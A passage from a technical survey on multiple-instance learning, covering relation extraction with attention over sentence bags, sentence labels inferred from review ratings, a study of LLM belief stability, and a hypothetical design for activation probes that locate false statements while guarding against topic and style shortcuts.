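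The largest reported difference was for "founded", where precision in the top 100 rose from 45% to 72%. Most errors under distant supervision came from phrases such as "director of". Founders are often directors too, so these phrases appear in founders' bags and gain weight. The new rule reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. If a founder and a company appear together in only one sentence, and that sentence contains "director of", the rule selects it as the witness. When the assumption holds, small bags are more informative than large ones, but they also do more harm when it fails.

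Later work replaced the hidden labels with pooling. In 2016, Lin, Shen and colleagues, in *Neural Relation Extraction with Selective Attention over Instances*, turned each sentence into a vector $x_i$ with a small neural network and combined the vectors by attention:

$$e_i = x_i A r, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad s = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Here $r$ is a learned vector for the relation and $A$ is a diagonal matrix of learned weights. The attention weights therefore depend on the relation. A sentence about somebody's childhood can get a high weight for "place of birth" and a low one for "founded".

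Lin and colleagues compared attention with averaging, with using only the most likely sentence, and with ordinary training on single sentences. All three bag methods beat ordinary training. Attention had the highest precision at every level of recall (the share of known facts that a system finds), while averaging and using only the most likely sentence did about as well as each other. This tie is less surprising given that the training data have 522,611 sentences for 281,270 pairs, or fewer than two per pair on average. Every pooling rule gives the same result on a bag of one sentence. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the rules would compare on documents with eight or more statements.

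### When no sentence states the relation

A database may record that a person died in a certain city, while the newspaper mentions the person and the city together only for other reasons. The bag is then positive but has no witness. *Distant Supervision Relation Extraction with Intra-Bag and Inter-Bag Attentions* (2019) calls this the noisy bag problem. Yuan, Liu and colleagues write in *Cross-relation Cross-bag Attention for Distantly-supervised Relation Extraction* (2018) that it affects many pairs.

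Attention alone cannot handle a bag in which no sentence states the relation, because its weights must add up to 1. If the bag has three sentences, they still share the full weight, and the network learns during training to treat them as evidence. If it has only one, that sentence gets a weight of 1 whatever it contains.

Yuan and colleagues add another level of attention. They group three bags with the same relation into a "superbag" and let the network give more weight to the better bags. If, for example, 30% of bags had no witness, independently of each other, all three bags in a group would lack one only $0.3^3$, or about 3%, of the time. However, a label on a larger group gives less information about each sentence in it.

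They also make the relations compete for each sentence. One of their examples is a sentence about George Frideric Handel and Jimi Hendrix living at adjacent addresses in London. The sentence is good evidence that Hendrix lived there, so their method gives it less weight as evidence that he died there. With both additions, their method did better than ordinary attention with two kinds of sentence network.

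Documents marked "contains a falsehood" can lack a witness too, if the reviewer made a mistake or the document misleads only by omission. Superbags would work there without change. Competition between relations would help less unless the labels also distinguish kinds of error, because otherwise a probe for falsehood has only one relation to learn.

### Sentence labels from review ratings

A review has one rating and many sentences, and researchers have used the ratings to learn which sentences are favorable and which are critical. The standard assumption fits this task badly because the rating doesn't determine the label of any one sentence. A two-star restaurant review may include praise for the dessert, and a four-star review may include a complaint about the waiter. It is more plausible that the rating reflects a weighted average of the sentences' sentiment, which is one of the collective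 assumptions.

*Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning* (Peng and Zhang, 2019) briefly describes two approaches from this literature. Kotzias and colleagues (2015) encouraged their model to make similar predictions for similar sentences. Angelidis and Lapata (2018) combined the sentence predictions with gated attention, which can give little weight to a neutral sentence such as "We sat by the window."

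The similarity constraint lets reviews inform one another. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty

$$\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j)\,(s_i - s_j)^2$$

where $k$ is large for similar sentences. If "The service was slow" appears mostly in one-star reviews, the penalty also lowers the score of "Our waiter was slow" in a four-star review.

The same penalty could harm a probe for falsehood. "The bridge opened in 1923" and "The bridge opened in 1932" are almost identical, and their activations are probably close together, so the penalty would push their scores together even though one is false and the other true. Praise and complaint usually differ in wording, whereas a false statement can differ from a true one by a single digit. Peng and Zhang object more generally that a suitable measure of similarity is hard to design for text.

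Their own method estimates the error rate on single instances without any instance labels. Let $L(f(x), 1)$ be the loss if instance $x$ is positive and $L(f(x), 0)$ the loss if it is negative, and let $\pi_0$ be the share of all instances that are negative. The estimate is

$$R(f) = \underset{\text{all instances}}{\text{mean}} L(f(x), 1) \;+\; \pi_0 \underset{\text{negative bags}}{\text{mean}} \big[L(f(x), 0) - L(f(x), 1)\big]$$

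The first term treats every instance as positive, which is wrong for the negative ones. The second term corrects this by using the negative bags, where every instance is known to be negative. Auer used the same kind of subtraction to learn boxes.

The proof assumes that the negative instances in positive bags look like those in negative bags. Peng and Zhang tested the method on artificial bags of one to nine randomly drawn pictures or newsgroup posts, and report that it labelled instances about as well as a model trained on instance labels. Random drawing makes the assumption true, so this result may not hold for real documents.

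### Probes that read two statements

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, released in September 2026, trains sAwMIL probes on single statements and on pairs of statements, but each bag still contains the tokens of one input. The paper studies how well a model's belief in a statement persists when the model reads that statement after another one. It uses 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and the three data sets from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad.

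One probe classifies single statements as true, false or neither. A statement $P$ counts as a belief if the probe calls it true. A second probe then reads inputs of the form "Given $x$, $P$." for every other statement $x$ that the first probe did not call false. The stability of $P$ is the share of these statements after which its probability of being true stays above a threshold $t$:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } p(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

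The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability that the first probe gave to any belief. If $P$ stays above $t$ after 900 of 1,000 other statements, its stability is 0.9.

Combined statements need new examples and new labels, so the first probe does not score the pairs. If $x$ is true or "neither", the pair gets the label of $P$, and if $x$ is false, the pair is "neither" regardless of the label of $P$. For example, "Given Paris is in Spain, Oslo is in Norway" is "neither", though its second half is true. The training set has 6,750 pairs, spread evenly over the nine combinations of labels, and 3,750 of them are "neither". A third probe takes "$x$ and $P$" as input and has a separate class for each of the nine combinations.

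Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a typical average of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical statements. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable for their probability across models. The correlation was positive for 99% of pairs of models but modest, with medians between 0.23 and 0.31.

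The researchers tested whether stability predicts behaviour by matching beliefs with nearly equal probabilities and having a simulated user express doubt three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and data set. Most of the 36 differences are uncertain, since the 95% interval includes zero in 24 combinations. It lies entirely above zero in 11 and entirely below zero in one. The measure of movement also includes shifts towards the model's first answer.

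The levels of stability are harder to interpret than the rankings. The threshold comes from the single-statement probe, but the probabilities that must exceed it come from a probe calibrated on pairs, which have a different mix of labels. About 38% of the single statements about cities are true, compared with only 22% of the training pairs. The probe calibrated on pairs will tend to give lower probabilities of truth for the same evidence, so some of the apparent instability may come from the label mix. The third probe gave nearly all beliefs a stability close to 1 but ranked them similarly, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.81.

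The study provides little evidence that the bags were essential. A support vector machine that used only the last token broadly reproduced the main findings. The study's version of sAwMIL also allows positive labels only on the last two tokens of an input, so the first statement in a pair can affect the positive training examples only through its effect on those tokens' activations.

None of these probes treats a statement as an instance. One search for activation probes whose bags are sets of statements, reasoning steps or answers found none, which suggests that they are rare but does not rule them out. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains a model to score reasoning steps from outcome labels. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, train probes on activations to predict how important each reasoning step is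 to the final answer. The probes can do this before the model has written the later steps, so activations contain useful information about whole steps. However, the probes predict whether a step is important, not whether it is wrong.

### An illustrative design

As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer has marked each of 200 documents "contains a falsehood" or "no falsehood". Each document has eight statements, and half of the documents contain exactly one false statement, while the rest contain none.

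| Use | Faulty documents | Error-free documents |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 60 | 40 |
| Setting the threshold | 0 | 30 |
| Testing | 40 | 30 |

The language model can process each statement alone or process the document from the beginning. Processing the document in sequence provides the context needed to interpret "It" in "It opened in 1923", and a later statement's activation may encode that the statement contradicts an earlier one. But every activation after an error can also contain information about that error, so a true statement may get the highest score. Order also matters. In the belief stability study, changing "$x$ and $P$" to "$P$ and $x$" changed the estimated probabilities, even with a separate probe trained for each order.

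In this design, the language model processes each statement separately, because the aim is to find the false one. Words such as "it" must first be replaced with the names they stand for. The probe cannot detect contradictions between statements, so the reviewer should mark a document only if at least one of its statements is false by itself.

Each statement is represented by the activation at its final full stop, where the claim is complete. For short statements with one claim, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that using the last token worked about as well as using all the tokens. The activation comes from the layer where the probe ranks documents best in cross-validation on the training set. Each split must keep a document's eight statements together.

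**Scoring and pooling.** A linear probe scores each statement for falsehood, and the document gets the highest score:

$$s_i = w \cdot x_i + b, \qquad S = \max(s_1, \dots, s_8)$$

Training compares $S$ with the document's label. It can begin with the mean of the scores and move gradually to the maximum, as Obeso and colleagues did with spans. The weights need a strong penalty because the training set has only 800 statements. If each activation has 4,096 entries, a linear probe without a penalty can almost certainly fit any set of scores for those statements, so perfect accuracy on the training documents would not be evidence that the probe works on new ones.

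Single-instance learning should be the baseline, and it may be hard to beat. Copying each document's label to its statements marks 480 training statements as false, of which only 60 are. The other 420 are true, as are all 320 statements in the error-free documents. By the earlier calculation for support vector machines, weighting mistakes on statements from error-free documents slightly more than $420/320$ (about 1.3) times as heavily is enough to move a typical true statement to the correct side.

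The threshold is the third-highest score the probe gives to the 30 error-free documents reserved for setting it. If new error-free documents are like these 30, the chance that one scores above the threshold is $3/31$, or 9.7%. Using the highest score instead would lower the chance to $1/31$, or 3.2%. A 1% false-alarm rate would require at least 99 such documents.

The threshold is valid only for documents of eight statements. If each statement triggers false alarms independently, a rate of 9.7% for eight statements becomes 18% for sixteen.

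To check the scores of single statements, a reviewer marks every statement in 20 of the faulty test documents, which takes 160 judgements. The main measure is how often the false statement has the highest score in its document. Guessing would find the false statement in 2.5 of the 20 documents on average, and in six or more about 3% of the time. The marked documents are not used for training or for choosing the layer.

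The test on whole documents used only 40 faulty and 30 error-free documents, so an AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.10.

A trial run on artificial documents would show whether the training procedure works at all. These documents can be made from any collection of statements already marked true or false, such as statements about cities, by placing one false statement among randomly chosen true ones. Bunescu and Mooney used the same method to build their protein bags. Because the true statements are chosen at random, documents with and without a false statement have the same mix of subjects, so a probe that fails on them is unlikely to work on real documents.

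### Learning the topic instead

Suppose 80% of the faulty documents are about obscure people, but only 20% of the error-free ones are. A probe could learn to score statements by how obscure their subject is. This rule would classify whole documents with an AUROC of 0.80, but it would not help identify which statement is false. Max pooling does not prevent this, because obscurity predicts the positive class.

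Marked statements reveal the problem only if the reviewer compares statements within a document. If the reviewer instead pools the 160 marked statements with the 240 from the error-free test documents, the obscurity rule has an AUROC of 0.69 on single statements, which looks like moderate success. The AUROC is above 0.5 because false statements come only from faulty documents, which are mostly about obscure people. Within a document, all eight statements have the same subject and therefore the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

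Peng and Zhang's estimate of the error rate would be badly misled here. In the training set, 740 of the 800 statements are true, so $\pi_0 = 0.925$. Let the loss be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. A perfect probe gets

$$0.925 + 0.925 \times (0 - 1) = 0$$

which is correct. The obscurity rule calls 44% of all the statements true, and in the error-free documents it calls 20% false and 80% true. Its estimate is

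$$0.44 + 0.925 \times (0.2 - 0.8) = -0.115$$

The obscurity rule's actual error rate is 51.5%, yet training that minimised this estimate would prefer it to a perfect probe. This happens because true statements are mostly about obscure people in faulty documents but not in error-free ones, which violates the assumption behind the proof. A clearly negative estimate is at least a warning, since an error rate cannot be below zero.

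Length and style can mislead a probe in the same way. If the error-free documents came from an encyclopedia and a language model wrote the faulty ones, the statements in the faulty documents may all share phrasing habits. If the faulty documents contain more detail, their statements may be longer. A first check is to train a classifier on word counts and lengths alone. If it ranks the documents as well as the probe does, the document scores are no evidence that the probe detects falsehood.

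A stronger test compares each of the 20 marked documents with a corrected copy, in which the reviewer changes only what is false, such as "1923" to "1932". The copy has the same topic and style and nearly the same length. Because the model reads each statement alone, seven of the eight vectors are also identical. A probe that relies on obscurity gives both versions the same score. A probe that detects falsehood should score the original higher in most pairs. By chance, the original would score higher in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. The document scores tie when the same true statement scores highest in both versions, so the test should also compare the changed statement's scores directly.

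Another test reverses the link between topic and label by using new documents, where the faulty ones are mostly about famous people and the error-free ones are mostly about obscure people. If the proportions are exactly reversed, the AUROC of the obscurity rule falls from 0.80 to 0.20. This test requires no marked statements, but each possible shortcut needs its own set of documents, whereas the corrected copies test for topic, length and style together.

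Even a probe that passes with corrected copies might be detecting familiarity. The model has probably read "opened in 1932" about this bridge more often than "opened in 1923", so the correction makes the statement more familiar as well as true. Common misconceptions can separate truth from familiarity, because the false version is the more familiar one. If the probe gives the misconception a lower falsehood score than its correction, it is probably responding to familiarity.

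It is best to control for topic before training. For each faulty document about a minor painter, the trainer can choose an error-free one about another minor painter, from the same source and of similar length. This matching needs only document labels, and it makes the painter's obscurity useless for predicting those labels.
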